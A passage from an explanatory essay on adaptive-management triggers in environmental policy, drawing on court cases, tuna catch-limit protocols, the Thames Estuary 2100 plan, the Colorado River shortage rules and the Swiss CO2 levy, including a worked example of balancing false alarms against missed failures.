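| Pinedale Anticline gas field, Wyoming | Mule deer fall by 15 per cent | The land agency picks from listed measures, such as lease buyouts |
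| Rocky Mountain National Park | Vegetation shows no improvement after five years | More fencing, elk fertility control, possibly wolves |
| Montana wolves | More than 20 breeding pairs | The state allows an annual hunt |

A precise number is not enough to make a trigger firm. The Pinedale trigger is exact, but the agency can choose a mild response from the list. The Columbia River plan names four areas for action but leaves room to argue over which declines are significant. At Plum Creek, the words "with logging" could matter more than the one-degree threshold, because someone may have to show that logging rather than a hot summer warmed the stream.

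That is difficult without a comparison site, and the three plans in the shorter article had neither controls nor feedback loops specified in advance. Schultz and Nie therefore prefer to call most of these arrangements contingency planning. If the deer decline, the agency responds, whether or not it understands why they declined. Nearly all the triggers in the table are based on conditions. The one in Rocky Mountain National Park comes closest to being based on understanding, since five years without improvement is evidence that the original measures don't work as expected.

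Whether a trigger could be enforced depended mainly on which laws applied and how specifically the agency had written it. Nie and Schultz found that agencies can choose to make monitoring and responses binding. They recommend setting deadlines for both and stating clearly at the start who will design, carry out, interpret and pay for the monitoring. Much of the conflict in their cases came from those questions, the choice of baseline, and how cautious the trigger should be.

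### What US courts have required

In 2010, J. B. Ruhl and Robert Fischman reviewed 31 federal court decisions on adaptive management. The agencies lost more than half, according to Schultz and Nie. The judges wanted assurance that a plan would meet its legal standard, such as the Endangered Species Act's ban on jeopardising a listed species, even if the first set of measures failed. They did not object to adaptation as such, but an agency that admitted uncertainty had to show a clear plan for monitoring and for responses within its own power.

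In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Kempthorne* (2007), a federal court rejected a plan for the delta smelt, a small fish threatened by water pumping in California's Sacramento–San Joaquin river system. The plan listed trigger values, but reaching one only led biologists to meet and recommend measures, which managers could decline. In a 2008 case about salmon in the same river system, the court accepted the adaptive part of the plan because the monitoring, triggers and responses were legally enforceable. A trigger that leads only to a meeting therefore may not satisfy a court that must be sure of the result.

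The National Environmental Policy Act complicates adaptive management because it requires agencies to study environmental effects before they act. Courts have let agencies analyse a large adaptive plan first and leave site details for later. They have also sometimes let an agency change course without a new study, provided that the change and its effects stay within the range it originally analysed. This rewards agencies for working out possible responses early, but it helps less with surprises, which are likely to fall outside that range.

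Judges have also accepted deliberate experiments. One upheld a forest plan that exposed California spotted owls to some short-term risk, because the agency had modelled the likely effects and committed to monitoring them. But in 2005 the Forest Service used adaptive management to justify looser planning. Its new rules made forest plans "strategic and aspirational" and removed a standard for keeping wildlife populations viable. A court found that the Service had broken three federal laws in adopting them.

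Fischman and Ruhl's *Judging Adaptive Management Practices of U.S. Agencies* (2016) covers federal court opinions published up to the start of 2015. The faults courts found most often were unclear objectives, missing monitoring thresholds, and no defined action for when a threshold was reached.

### How often managers complete the loop

Outside the courts the record is also poor. In *Challenges in Adaptive Management of Riparian and Coastal Ecosystems* (1997), Walters reviewed 25 planning exercises he had taken part in. Seven led to large management experiments, and he considered only two of those well designed. In *Is Adaptive Management Helping to Solve Fisheries Problems?* (2007), he counted more than 100 attempts and judged most of them failures, because nobody carried out an experimental programme.

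Westgate, Likens and Lindenmayer's *Adaptive Management of Biological Systems* (2013) is a more systematic review. It identifies 61 articles on 54 projects whose authors said they were practising adaptive management. Only 13 projects had published monitoring data of their own. Some of the others may have used their data without publishing it, so 13 out of 54 is not strictly a success rate. But outsiders find it hard to trust a revision if they cannot see the evidence for it.

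Walters blamed the failures on a shortage of money for monitoring, decision-makers who would not admit uncertainty, and a lack of people willing to run a complicated programme. The court cases suggest a further reason, which is that agencies are tempted to write vague triggers because opponents can sue them for ignoring precise ones. Agencies with vague plans also lose in court, but usually later, when a different manager may be in charge.

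### Does adaptive management postpone decisions?

The legal scholar Holly Doremus warned in 2001 that adaptive management could become a "smokescreen" for agencies avoiding their responsibilities. An agency can approve a project now and promise to deal with any harm later, when the project will be harder to stop. She thought this could happen without bad faith. Political pressure affects which questions an agency studies and which controversies it avoids, and it has more influence when the promise to adapt is open-ended.

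Defenders can reply that the alternative is often a single decision made on poor evidence and never revisited. The mallard programme produces a decision every year, despite the biologists' remaining disagreements. Doremus herself wanted to repair the method, not abandon it, by having parties agree in advance on specific steps to take if monitoring showed a decline, backed by compulsory monitoring, disclosure and citizen lawsuits. Agreeing early also settles the response before the controversy becomes heated. This answers her objection when the steps are specific, but not for the many plans that promise to consider further measures.

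Later defenders of adaptive management have concentrated on the institutions. Robin Craig and J. B. Ruhl argue in *Designing Administrative Law for Adaptive Management* (2014) that US law requires too much procedure for each separate decision. They propose full public comment and court review when an agency adopts an adaptive plan, and lighter procedures for later adjustments that stay within it. This is reasonable if the original plan is specific, but under a vague plan the agency gets lighter scrutiny for choices that nobody has properly examined.

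The duck programme is moving partly in that direction. In June 2026 the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Process for Authorizing Seasonal Migratory Game Bird Hunting* (2026) replaced yearly federal rulemaking on hunting seasons with a memorandum every three years. The Service will still set harvest levels annually and can update the memorandum early. The Department of the Interior's *Interior Finalizes Streamlined Process for Migratory Game Bird Hunting Seasons* (2026) announced in August that the change was becoming final.

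The new procedure may not face a hard test soon. In its *Waterfowl Season Outlook*, Ducks Unlimited, a conservation group, expects the Service to recommend liberal seasons in all four flyways again for 2027–28. The Service has followed less welcome results for scaup, another kind of duck, recommending restrictive limits for the 2022, 2024 and 2025 seasons. But it has not yet used the present system to cut the general duck season, which would affect far more hunters.

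## Choosing what to measure and where to set the threshold

A "significant decline" in salmon, or a stream that warms "with logging", is a poor trigger partly because nobody can read either off an instrument. A usable indicator tracks what the parties care about and gives a reading early enough for them to act. Neither side can easily manipulate it, and both accept it before they know what it will show.

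It is hard to find one indicator that does all this. Southern bluefin tuna, a valuable and badly depleted fish that several countries catch, is an example. The cheapest measure of the stock is the catch rate, roughly the number of fish a longline boat catches for a given number of hooks. It is available every year, but the crews choose where to fish and report their own catches. (AI developers are in a similar position when they test their own models for dangerous capabilities.) The number of breeding adults is closer to what the parties care about, but a run of poor spawning years takes a long time to affect it, so scientists also estimate the number of two-year-olds.

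One of the main lessons of *Salvaged pearls* (2008) is that parties should agree on how to monitor, share and verify data before they start designing a rule. The paper describes the Commission for the Conservation of Southern Bluefin Tuna (CCSBT), which sets the global catch limit for the species. From 2002 to 2006, the commission developed a rule for calculating the limit from agreed measurements. Its scientists reached consensus in 2005, and the members adopted the rule in principle. Then it emerged that fleets had under-reported their catches for years, and the commission did not put the rule into effect.

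### Balancing false alarms against misses

Even honest measurements are noisy, so the parties have to decide how low a reading must be before they reopen the terms. Suppose an indicator averages 100 if the old understanding holds and 80 if it has failed, with normally distributed errors and a standard deviation of 10 in both cases. The chance of failure is 10 per cent. A false reopening costs 1 and a missed one costs 5. If the parties reopen whenever a single reading falls below t, the expected cost is

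C(t) = 0.9 × 1 × Φ((t − 100)/10) + 0.1 × 5 × [1 − Φ((t − 80)/10)],

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The first term is the cost of false alarms and the second the cost of misses.

Raising t slightly adds some false alarms and removes some misses. At the best threshold the two effects cancel out, which happens where 0.9 times the height of the bell curve around 100 equals 0.5 times the height of the curve around 80. A reading at the threshold must therefore be 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 times as likely under failure as under the old understanding. For two normal curves with the same spread, this gives

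t = 90 − (10²/20) × ln 1.8 = 90 − 5 × 0.588 ≈ 87.

The table compares this threshold with alternatives. The last column gives the average number of readings before an alarm if the understanding has failed and the parties keep testing.

| Rule for reopening | False alarms | Misses | Expected cost | Readings to detect a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reading below 90 | 15.9% | 15.9% | 0.222 | 1.2 |
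| One reading below 87 | 9.7% | 24.2% | 0.208 | 1.3 |
| One reading below 85 | 6.7% | 30.9% | 0.214 | 1.4 |
| Two in a row below 87 | 0.9% | 42.5% | 0.221 | 3.1 |
| Two in a row below 93 | 5.9% | 18.4% | 0.145 | 2.3 |

The best single-reading rule misses a quarter of failures, even though a miss is five times as bad as a false alarm. This is because the old understanding is nine times as likely to be right as wrong, so there are many more chances for a false alarm. Even with the threshold at 87, slightly more than half of all reopenings would be false alarms. Parties who expect every reopening to prove justified will be disappointed, even when the rule is working as well as it can.

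The exact threshold matters less than the assumed costs of misses and false alarms. Choosing 85 instead of 87 raises the expected cost by only 3 per cent. But if a missed failure costs 20 instead of 5, the best threshold is 94, and if a miss costs no more than a false alarm, it is 79. A floodplain manager and a dam operator could therefore agree on all the science and still want thresholds 15 points apart. They are bargaining over whose losses count, and it helps to do this openly before anyone takes the first reading.

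### Waiting for a second reading

If the errors in the readings are independent, requiring two readings in a row below 87 instead of one cuts false alarms from 9.7 to 0.9 per cent, but it raises misses from 24 to 43 per cent and increases the expected loss. Requiring a second reading helps only if the parties also raise the threshold. Two readings in a row below 93 produce fewer false alarms and fewer misses than one reading below 87.

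Averaging the two readings works better still. If the parties reopen when the average is below 88.5, the false alarm rate is about 5 per cent and the miss rate about 11 per cent. A reading of 70 followed by one of 94 is strong evidence of failure, and it triggers a reopening under the averaging rule but not under the two-in-a-row rule.

If readings are annual, requiring a second one also delays the first possible alarm by a year. With the threshold at 93, the wait is worthwhile if an extra year under a failed understanding does less than about 0.8 units of harm, on the scale where a complete miss does 5. But false alarms add up over a long agreement. A trigger that needs only one annual reading below 87 would give a false alarm about once every 10 years, so a 30-year agreement would have a 95 per cent chance of at least one. A trigger that needs two in a row below 93 would give one about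 once every 21 years.

These figures hold only if the errors are independent. A drought can lower the groundwater two years in a row, and then the second reading partly repeats the first. False alarms will therefore be more common than the table shows, and the parties may do better to wait for a second kind of measurement than for a second year of the same one.

### Leaving time to act

So far the threshold depends only on the costs of error, but the remedy may take decades. If harm begins at level H and the indicator moves towards it at a steady rate r, the trigger has to come no later than

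H − r × (time to detect + time to decide + time to act).

Suppose a flood wall becomes inadequate once the sea has risen 60 centimetres. The sea rises 1 centimetre a year, and the authorities need 5 years to confirm the rise, 5 to decide and 20 to build, so they have to set the trigger at 30 centimetres. If the rise then speeds up to 1.5 centimetres a year, the new wall will be finished ten years late. The trigger is a measured condition, but the level at which it is set depends on a forecast, and the parties have to move it if the forecast turns out to be wrong.

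Nichols, Eaton and Martin (2014), in *Thresholds for Conservation and Management*, distinguish the utility threshold, the level people want to avoid, from the decision threshold, the level at which managers should act. In their example, hikers may disturb golden eagles in a national park in Alaska, and managers want to close as few nesting sites to hikers as possible while keeping enough sites occupied. In a version with 90 sites, the best policy closes none while eagles occupy 80 or more, but under one model it closes six as soon as the number drops to 79, so managers act while the eagles are still doing well. Nichols and colleagues contrast this with waiting for a statistically significant decline, by which time the harm has already started.

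Dynamic adaptive policy pathways, a planning method Haasnoot and colleagues published in 2013, applies the same idea to a sequence of decisions. Planners list several possible actions, work out the conditions under which each would stop meeting its objectives, and identify the points at which they could switch to another. *Supporting decision making through adaptive tools in a changing climate*, by Lawrence, Bell and colleagues, adapts the method for local councils in New Zealand. It uses an early signal as a warning and a later trigger for making the decision, both before the community reaches the "adaptation threshold" it wants to avoid.

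They also explain why a single flood is a bad trigger for flood planning. Floods are so erratic that even the largest on record is not enough to show that the climate has changed their pattern, and councils need to compare many years of floods with the past. Lawrence and colleagues tested a flood trigger that was more likely to be right than wrong, but they did not think it reliable enough to guide investment on its own and recommend combining it with social and economic indicators.

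### The Thames Estuary 2100 plan

London's plan for tidal flooding is a working example. The British government approved it in 2012, and England's Environment Agency carries it out with local partners. According to the Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2016), planners assumed that the sea would rise 90 centimetres by 2100 but made the plan adaptable to a rise of up to 2.7 metres. They chose ten indicators to monitor, because the risk also depends on things other than sea level, such as the condition of the flood defences.

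The Environment Agency checks every five years whether the Thames estuary has changed as its plan projected, and every ten years it reviews all the plan's recommendations (*Thames Estuary 2100*, 2021). The first ten-year review found that sea level rise had accelerated over recent decades and that climate change was making the defences deteriorate faster. According to the Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*, it responded by bringing forward the deadline for adapting defences upstream of the Thames Barrier, the movable flood gate that protects London, by 15 years to 2050. It also moved the deadline for deciding the Barrier's future from 2050 to 2040 and kept every option open until then.

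The Environment Agency aims to have the chosen option in place by 2070, 30 years after the decision. At a steady 90 centimetres a century, the sea would rise 27 centimetres in those 30 years, and at a steady 2.7 metres a century it would rise 81 centimetres. The trigger for a new barrier therefore has to come very early, when people in London may see little sign of trouble.

In August 2026, the Environment Agency added a non-technical summary of the latest check, the 15-year monitoring review, to its main page for the plan, *Thames Estuary 2100 (TE2100)* (2023). The system seems to have worked well so far, in that monitoring led to earlier deadlines long before the Barrier became inadequate. But the Agency runs both the monitoring and the plan, so it does not have to persuade an opponent who would lose from an earlier date. Two states sharing a river would find it much harder to bring a deadline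 forward.

### Catch rules and exceptional circumstances

Fisheries scientists have found a way to tie a trigger on understanding to numbers. They start with a management procedure, a fixed recipe that specifies which data to collect, how to analyse them and how to turn the results into a catch limit. Before anyone adopts the recipe, they test it by simulation. Punt et al. (2014) describe this method, management strategy evaluation, as a way to compare whole combinations of data collection, analysis and decision rules by how well they meet the managers' objectives. It works roughly as follows:

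1. Scientists build many models of the fishery that fit the past data but make different assumptions, for example about natural deaths or how well a depleted stock reproduces.
2. They use each model to generate future data, including realistic measurement errors.
3. They apply the candidate rule to those data, remove the resulting catch from the simulated stock, and repeat this for many years.
4. They choose a rule that meets the objectives across the range of models.

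The simulations also give the range in which real data should fall if the models are roughly right. When real data fall outside that range, scientists call it an exceptional circumstance. CCSBT's *Metarules for the Cape Town Procedure*, the protocol for the current tuna rule, defines the range as the middle 95 per cent of the simulated values.

This solves much of the drafting problem that the Danube states faced. The parties only have to record what they expect to see if their understanding is right, rather than predict how it will fail. It also detects a problem that Bayesian updating misses. In the earlier mallard example, a count of 9.5 million moved nearly all the weight to the less wrong of two bad models, but the count would have been above the 95 per cent range for both.

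Punt et al. stress that the method still depends on how well the scientists represent uncertainty. If they include very different models, the range may be so wide that almost nothing falls outside it. The 95 per cent figure is also a convention, not one derived from the consequences of error. In the example with means of 100 and 80, it would put the lower threshold at 80.4 and miss 48 per cent of failures. False alarms are still common with several indicators. With three independent ones, at least one will fall outside its range in 14 per cent of years even if the models are right.

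This is a good reason not to suspend the catch rule automatically, and the tuna protocol separates finding exceptional circumstances from deciding how to respond. Each year the commission's scientific committee checks the data, the catches and the way the fleets operate. It does a full stock assessment every three years and reviews the rule every six. The CCSBT's examples of exceptional circumstances include missing data and new knowledge about the population, as well as readings outside the range. If the committee finds any, it judges how severe they are and advises the commission to keep the calculated limit, gather more evidence, review the rule or set a different limit. The protocol forbids using this process for "tinkering" with the limit.

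### How the tuna protocol has worked

The commission has used a simulation-tested rule since 2011, first the Bali Procedure and then the Cape Town Procedure, which replaced it in 2019. The scientists have considered or declared exceptional circumstances many times.

| Year | Problem | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Aerial count of young fish very low, at the edge of the range | Further analysis |
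| 2014–2016 | Possible catches that the rule did not account for | Request for better catch data |
| 2019 | Abnormally high catch rate for 2018 | New statistical method, adopted in 2022 |
| 2025 | Budget cuts to the monitoring of young fish | Request to restore the programme |
| 2026 | Very high catch rate for 2025 | Calculated limit kept |

The committee did not recommend overriding the rule's limit in any of these years, but the finding led to other changes. The committee also responded to the end of the aerial survey by recommending a new way to count young fish, and the commission then replaced the whole procedure.

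The clearest case of changed understanding came in 2017, after genetic data on related fish had led scientists to revise their models. The new estimates of past adult numbers differed substantially from those behind the Bali Procedure. Preece, Davies and Hillary (2017), in *Meta-rules and exceptional circumstances considerations*, calculated an 88 per cent chance of reaching the interim rebuilding target by 2035, above the 70 per cent the commission had required. They thought this might count as an exceptional circumstance but advised against changing the next year's limit, since the news was good. The revised understanding would instead go into the models for testing the next rule.

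Two teams of scientists disagreed over whether the 2024 catch rate, the highest in a series going back to 1969, was within the simulated range. Takahashi and Itoh (2025), in *A check of operating model predictions from the viewpoint of implementation*, a paper from Japan's fisheries research agency, found no exceptional circumstances because the rate lay just inside the top of the range. Preece, Davies and Hillary (2025), in *Evaluation of exceptional circumstances*, written at Australia's national science agency, considered it to be on the edge of the range or over it. The Japanese fleet now fishes in so few places that a statistical model has to estimate catch rates elsewhere, and it had been predicting high rates in map squares where nobody fished. Neither team wanted to change the limit.

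The committee did declare exceptional circumstances that year, but it did so because the commission had cut its gene-tagging programme for budget reasons. In that programme, scientists take tissue from live two-year-old tuna, release the fish and look for the same DNA in later catches. According to CCSBT's *Chairman's report of the Thirtieth Meeting of the Extended Scientific Committee* (2025), the committee warned that without the programme the commission would be operating outside its own procedure. It still recommended raising the annual limit from 20,647 tonnes to 23,647 tonnes for 2027–2029, the largest increase the rule permits.

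Counting a change in the monitoring as a trigger is good design, because otherwise a party could disable the trigger by refusing to pay for the measurements. But here the members cut the monitoring programme and still received the maximum increase. The committee's main leverage was a warning that it would have to test the rule again if the cuts continued, alongside a full review already planned for 2027.

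A year later the catch rate was high again, and this time the committee declared it exceptional. The CCSBT still agreed to the limit of 23,647 tonnes, after the committee advised that the upward trend made the risk to the stock low. That reasoning is partly circular. Preece and colleagues had found in 2025 that the catch rate was the main reason for the increase, and if the high catch rate is a statistical artefact, it cannot be evidence that the stock is safe.

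Other evidence makes the decision easier to defend. The CCSBT reports that the 2026 stock assessment put the tuna's reproductive capacity at 28 per cent of its original level, up from 23 per cent in 2023. The assessment put the fishing rate at about 55 per cent of the rate that would produce the maximum sustainable catch. Scientists now expect the stock to reach the 30 per cent target by 2028, seven years early. The assessment also draws on the genetic data, though it is not completely independent because it too uses catch rates.

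The protocol has not yet been tested on a falling stock with a reading that implies a large cut. In that case, the metarules treat the calculated limit as a maximum and call for a reduction of at least "x%". The scientists would have to work out x from an urgent new assessment, and the commission would then decide whether to accept their figure.

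## Automatic adjustment compared with a duty to renegotiate

The tuna protocol leaves the size of an emergency cut open. Drafters who want to avoid this can use an automatic adjustment. The alternative is a duty to renegotiate, which requires the parties to talk but does not fix the result.

An automatic adjustment is quick, and people can plan for it because they know what they will lose and when. But the parties must finish bargaining before they see the evidence, and they can only write responses to events they have thought of. If they renegotiate instead, they can trade concessions and respond to unexpected events, but this may take years and they may never agree. Colorado River managers have tried both.

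### The 2007 shortage guidelines

The Colorado supplies about 40 million people in seven US states and Mexico. Its two largest reservoirs are Lake Powell and, downstream, Lake Mead, which depends on releases from Powell. The four Upper Basin states are Colorado, New Mexico, Utah and Wyoming. The Lower Basin states, Arizona, California and Nevada, take their water from Mead and normally receive 7.5 million acre-feet a year. (An acre-foot is about 1,233 cubic metres.)

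Between 1999 and 2007 the Colorado River's reservoirs fell from 94 to 54 per cent of capacity, and the federal government had no rule for when to cut deliveries or by how much. The Department of the Interior's *Colorado River Interim Guidelines for Lower Basin Shortages* (2007) set that rule. Each August the Bureau of Reclamation, which runs the dams, projects how high Lake Mead will stand on 1 January, in feet above sea level, and the projection determines the next year's deliveries. The table gives the total cut for the three Lower Basin states, in acre-feet. The last column includes the extra cuts the states accepted in 2019. A fact sheet from the Central Arizona Project (2022), which carries river water to Phoenix and Tucson, lists them by state.

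| Projected level of Lake Mead | 2007 cut | Cut with the 2019 additions |
|---|---|---|
| 1,075 to 1,090 feet | None | 200,000 |
| 1,050 to 1,075 feet | 333,000 | 533,000 |
| 1,045 to 1,050 feet | 417,000 | 617,000 |
| 1,025 to 1,045 feet | 417,000 | 867,000 to 1,017,000 |
| Below 1,025 feet | 500,000 | 1,100,000 |

Arizona bears nearly all of the 2007 cuts, including 320,000 of the first 333,000 acre-feet. California bears none, because its water rights are senior to those of the other two states.

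The 2007 guidelines also require the Secretary of the Interior to consult the seven states each year whenever Lake Mead is below 1,025 feet, to discuss whether the lake might fall below 1,000 feet and what else to do. The drafters used fixed cuts for the range they had modelled and consultation for anything worse.

The range turned out to be too optimistic. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Colorado River Interim Guidelines for Lower Basin Shortages* (2007), the environmental study for the rules, tested them against river flows sampled from the 1906 to 2005 record, but the river carried less in the years that followed. The Central Arizona Project (2017) described the proposed extra cuts as a way to bring the risk of Lake Mead falling to 1,020 feet back to about the level expected in 2007. Modelling from 2018 put the risk of a fall to around 1,020 feet by 2026 at 43 per cent without the extra cuts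 and 8 per cent with them. The states had a draft agreement by January 2017 but did not sign until May 2019. California then accepted cuts for the first time, starting at a lake level of 1,045 feet.

In August 2021 the Bureau of Reclamation projected that Lake Mead would end the year at about 1,065 feet, and it declared the first shortage in the river's history. According to the Colorado River Board of California (2021), Arizona lost 512,000 acre-feet, or 18 per cent of its annual share, Nevada 21,000 and Mexico 80,000. The cuts began in January 2022, and the parties did not have to negotiate them that autumn.

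### Why the cuts did not stop the decline

The same forecast also reduced the water entering Lake Mead. Circle of Blue's *Shrinking Reservoirs Trigger Deeper Water Cuts for Lower Colorado River* reported that Lake Powell was low too, and that under its own automatic rule it would release 7.48 million acre-feet in the coming year instead of 8.23 million or more. Mead would therefore receive at least 750,000 acre-feet less, which was more than the 613,000 that the cuts saved. Reclamation's forecasters expected Mead to drop another 30 feet by August 2023.

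The steps were also small compared with the shortfall. In a year when Powell releases 8.23 million acre-feet, tributaries bring Mead's supply to roughly 9 million. The three states normally take 7.5 million, Mexico takes 1.5 million, and evaporation and other losses take about 1.3 million, for a total of about 10.3 million. That leaves a deficit of about 1.3 million, and the deepest cut in the 2007 guidelines covers only 0.5 million of it.

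The 2019 additions could have closed this gap, but only if Lake Powell kept releasing 8.23 million acre-feet a year. The deepest combined cut, including contributions from Mexico and the federal government, is 1.475 million acre-feet, according to a table by Anne Castle, a water lawyer. The deficit is about 2 million if Powell releases 7.48 million, and about 3.5 million if it releases 6 million, as planned for 2026.

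The Colorado River Compact of 1922 made this much harder to correct. Its negotiators relied on records from unusually wet years and gave each basin 7.5 million acre-feet a year. A 1944 treaty allotted Mexico another 1.5 million, bringing the total to 16.5 million. Since 2000 the river has carried a little over 12 million a year on average. The Bureau of Reclamation (2026) reports that the years from 2000 to 2025 were drier than any 26-year period in a reconstruction going back to the year 760.

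The guidelines expressly left the compact's shares and the Upper Basin's obligations unchanged, however low Lake Mead fell. They reduced deliveries for a year at a time and restored the full 7.5 million acre-feet if the lake recovered. They had several triggers on conditions but no trigger on understanding, which would have required the states to reconsider the shares once evidence showed that the river was smaller than their predecessors had thought. It would be unfair to blame this simply on bad drafting, because the Department of the Interior could not have rewritten the compact on its own.

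It could, however, have used a rule that does not rely on a long-run average. The Department of the Interior's *Decision Framework for Colorado River Guidelines* (2026) describes one that officials later studied but did not choose. Under that rule, Powell would release 65 per cent of the river's average natural flow (what it would carry if nobody upstream took water from it) over the previous three years. A release of 8.23 million acre-feet would require an average flow of 12.7 million, and three years at 10 million would reduce the release to 6.5 million.

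Even this rule could conflict with the compact, which forbids the Upper Basin states to deplete the river's flow into the Lower Basin below 75 million acre-feet over any ten years. Ten years at 6.5 million acre-feet a year would deliver only 65 million. The states would then have to argue about whether the Upper Basin or the climate had caused the shortfall.

### The rules for 2027 and 2028

The 2007 guidelines and the 2019 additions were due to expire in 2026, and the federal government formally began work on replacements in June 2023. The seven states could not agree on any, even after the Secretary of the Interior brought their governors together several times. Meanwhile the basin had its lowest snowpack on record. By August 2026 Lakes Powell and Mead together held 12.5 million acre-feet, the least since before Powell began filling in 1963. The Department of the Interior concluded that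 the expiring rules "were not robust enough".

The federal government then imposed its own framework, which runs to 2036. It allows cuts of up to 3 million acre-feet a year in the Lower Basin but has no schedule linking them to lake levels. The Department of the Interior plans to issue detailed rules for two years at a time and says it will give priority to anything the states agree on.

The first set, the Department of the Interior's *Colorado River Guidelines for Coordinated Operations of Lake Powell and Lake Mead* (2026), drops the graduated steps for Lake Mead. The three states lose a flat 1.25 million acre-feet each year: 760,000 for Arizona, 440,000 for California and 50,000 for Nevada. This division applies only if the states sign an agreement; otherwise, the Secretary will divide the cut under existing law. If a forecast shows Mead falling below 1,010 feet within a year, the Secretary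 must consult the states and tribes on further action.

The rule for Lake Powell is more automatic. When the lake is low, operators can reduce its annual release from 7 to 6 million acre-feet to keep the surface at an elevation of 3,510 feet. A forecast below 3,500 feet requires consultation, because below 3,490 feet water can leave only through outlets that engineers are reluctant to rely on for long.

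Powell's new releases began on 1 October 2026, and the cuts to deliveries from Mead begin on 1 January 2027. Wyoming Public Media's *New Colorado River rules start Oct. 1* (2026) reports that the Lower Basin states had not signed their agreement by 1 October, although Arizona's chief negotiator was "very optimistic". Nevada sued the federal government three days after the decision. Duhownik's *Arizona joins lawsuit challenging Colorado River cuts* reports that Arizona joined the case in October, objecting that the plan imposes no mandatory cuts on the Upper Basin. In FOX 13 News' *The states' agreements for the Colorado River have expired, what happens next?* (2026), Utah's negotiator said that Upper Basin users already go short when there is little snow, and confirmed that the seven states had not negotiated in months.

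### The Swiss CO2 levy

Switzerland has charged a levy on fossil heating fuels since 2008. The government wrote most of the later increases into its regulations years ahead, each with an emissions threshold set as a percentage of the 1990 level. If emissions from these fuels exceeded the threshold in the test year, the levy rose two years later.

| From January | Francs per tonne of CO2 | Test year | Emissions above |
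|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 12 | 2006 | 94% |
| 2010 | 36 | 2008 | 86.5% |
| 2014 | 60 | 2012 | 79% |
| 2016 | 84 | 2014 | 78% |
| 2018 | 96 | 2016 | 73% |
| 2022 | 120 | 2020 | 67% |

The levy could rise more if emissions missed their target by more. In 2016 it would have risen only to 72 francs if emissions had been between 76 and 78 per cent, and in 2018 it would have gone straight to 120 francs if they had been above 76 per cent. A planned increase to 24 francs in 2009 did not happen, because emissions had fallen far enough.

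When a rise was due, opponents had no separate parliamentary vote to contest. The environment office published the emissions figures, and the new rate applied from the following January. The rule probably made each rise less contentious, but the government also returns about two thirds of the revenue to residents and businesses, which could have had the same effect.

Conflict arose when the government needed to raise the levy's legal cap of 120 francs. A revised act would have raised the cap to 210 francs and added a charge on airline tickets, but 51.6 per cent of voters rejected it in June 2021. Because they voted on the whole package, the result does not show what they thought of the levy alone. The levy still rose by a quarter, to 120 francs, in January 2022 because emissions in 2020 had exceeded the target under the old act.

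Parliament extended the main parts of that act until the end of 2024. A new act, in force since January 2025, keeps the levy at 120 francs and relies more on subsidies. The levy therefore no longer rises automatically, and raising it would again need a political decision.

### Does an automatic rule lock in a wrong model?

The two cases only partly support critics' argument that automatic rules bind the parties to whatever the drafters believed at the start. Both rules respond to results, so they can correct some errors without anyone finding the cause. Swiss officials did not need to know exactly how households would respond to 60 francs, because the rate would rise again if emissions stayed too high. Similarly, if the Colorado carries less water than expected, Lake Mead falls and the cuts grow.

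The wrong model did more harm by making the steps too small. The 2007 cuts moved in the right direction but could not cover the deficit. A rule can also keep applying the wrong remedy. For example, if emissions stay high because tenants cannot replace their landlords' boilers, raising the levy costs the tenants more without cutting emissions much.

An automatic rule also preserves terms that favour the parties who negotiated it. The Water Education Foundation's *Milestone Colorado River Management Plan Mostly Worked Amid Epic Drought, Review Finds* reports that federal and state officials largely overlooked the basin's tribes when developing the 2007 guidelines. Ten tribes in the basin hold or claim rights to about 2.8 million acre-feet of water a year, more than a fifth of the river's recent flow.

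Defenders of automatic rules reply that renegotiation tends to stall when the parties are under stress, and experience on the Colorado gives them considerable support. The states took more than two years to turn the draft of the 2019 additions into a signed agreement, although no shortage was yet in force. In June 2022, with the reservoirs falling fast, the head of the Bureau of Reclamation asked the seven states to find 2 to 4 million acre-feet of savings within 60 days, and they failed. The talks on the post-2026 rules also failed, with the reservoirs at their lowest.

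But the states did sometimes succeed. In 2023 the Lower Basin states agreed to save 3 million acre-feet by the end of 2026, after a wet winter had eased the pressure and the federal government had offered to pay for most of the savings. KJZZ's *Spending on Colorado River water conservation down by 70% under Trump administration* (2026) reports that federal spending on five water-saving programmes later fell from $675 million in one 18-month period to $200 million in the next. This drop may have made the latest talks harder, but so did the lack of water, and we cannot tell from one river which mattered more.

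On balance, the wrong-model objection is a reason to make automatic rules easy to revise, but only a weak reason to do without them. Under the 2007 guidelines, the states could still agree on larger cuts in 2019 and 2023, and the original cuts stayed in place while they negotiated. Without the guidelines, the states would have had to negotiate even the first 333,000 acre-feet of cuts during the drought.

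### Combining a small automatic step with talks

In a mixed design, meeting the trigger automatically brings in a small adjustment and starts talks on a larger one. This happened on the Colorado River in August 2021. The forecast that triggered the first shortage cuts included a pessimistic projection in which Lake Mead fell below 1,030 feet by July 2023, and the 2019 agreement required the parties to consult when a projection was that low. The automatic cuts took effect in January 2022 while the states looked for further savings.

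The small automatic step gives the parties more time to negotiate. Suppose Lake Mead is losing 1.3 million acre-feet a year and the parties need three years to agree. Without any cut, the lake loses 3.9 million acre-feet over that period, but with an automatic cut of 0.5 million a year it loses 2.4 million. Because the step is small and known in advance, it also gives farmers and cities some protection against hold-up when they invest. If the drafters' model is wrong, a small step does less damage than a large one.

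Two features of the design affect whether the talks succeed. One is whether the step grows while the talks continue. A fixed step can make the problem just tolerable enough for everyone to put off a decision. Drafters could instead make the step grow each year until the parties agree, up to a limit. For example, it might start at 0.5 million acre-feet and rise by 0.25 million a year to a maximum of 1.25 million.

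The parties' willingness to negotiate also depends on who loses from the automatic step. Under the 2007 guidelines, California and the Upper Basin states lost none of their deliveries when Lake Mead reached the first threshold, although any larger settlement needed their consent. Arizona, which faced cuts, had a much stronger reason to negotiate than they did. An automatic step is more likely to lead to an agreement if every party that can block the agreement loses something under that step. That would be difficult to arrange on the Colorado, because California has senior rights and the Upper Basin states maintain that the drought has already cut their supply.

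## Reopeners in settlements, permits and licences

The Colorado River Compact did not specify who would bear the loss if the river carried less water than the negotiators thought. Lawyers who draft settlements, permits and licences usually have to decide this at the start, because the company or landowner on the other side wants finality and will pay for it. Any loss the document does not assign to that party falls on the public, which either pays for it or lives with the unrepaired damage.

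### The Exxon Valdez settlement

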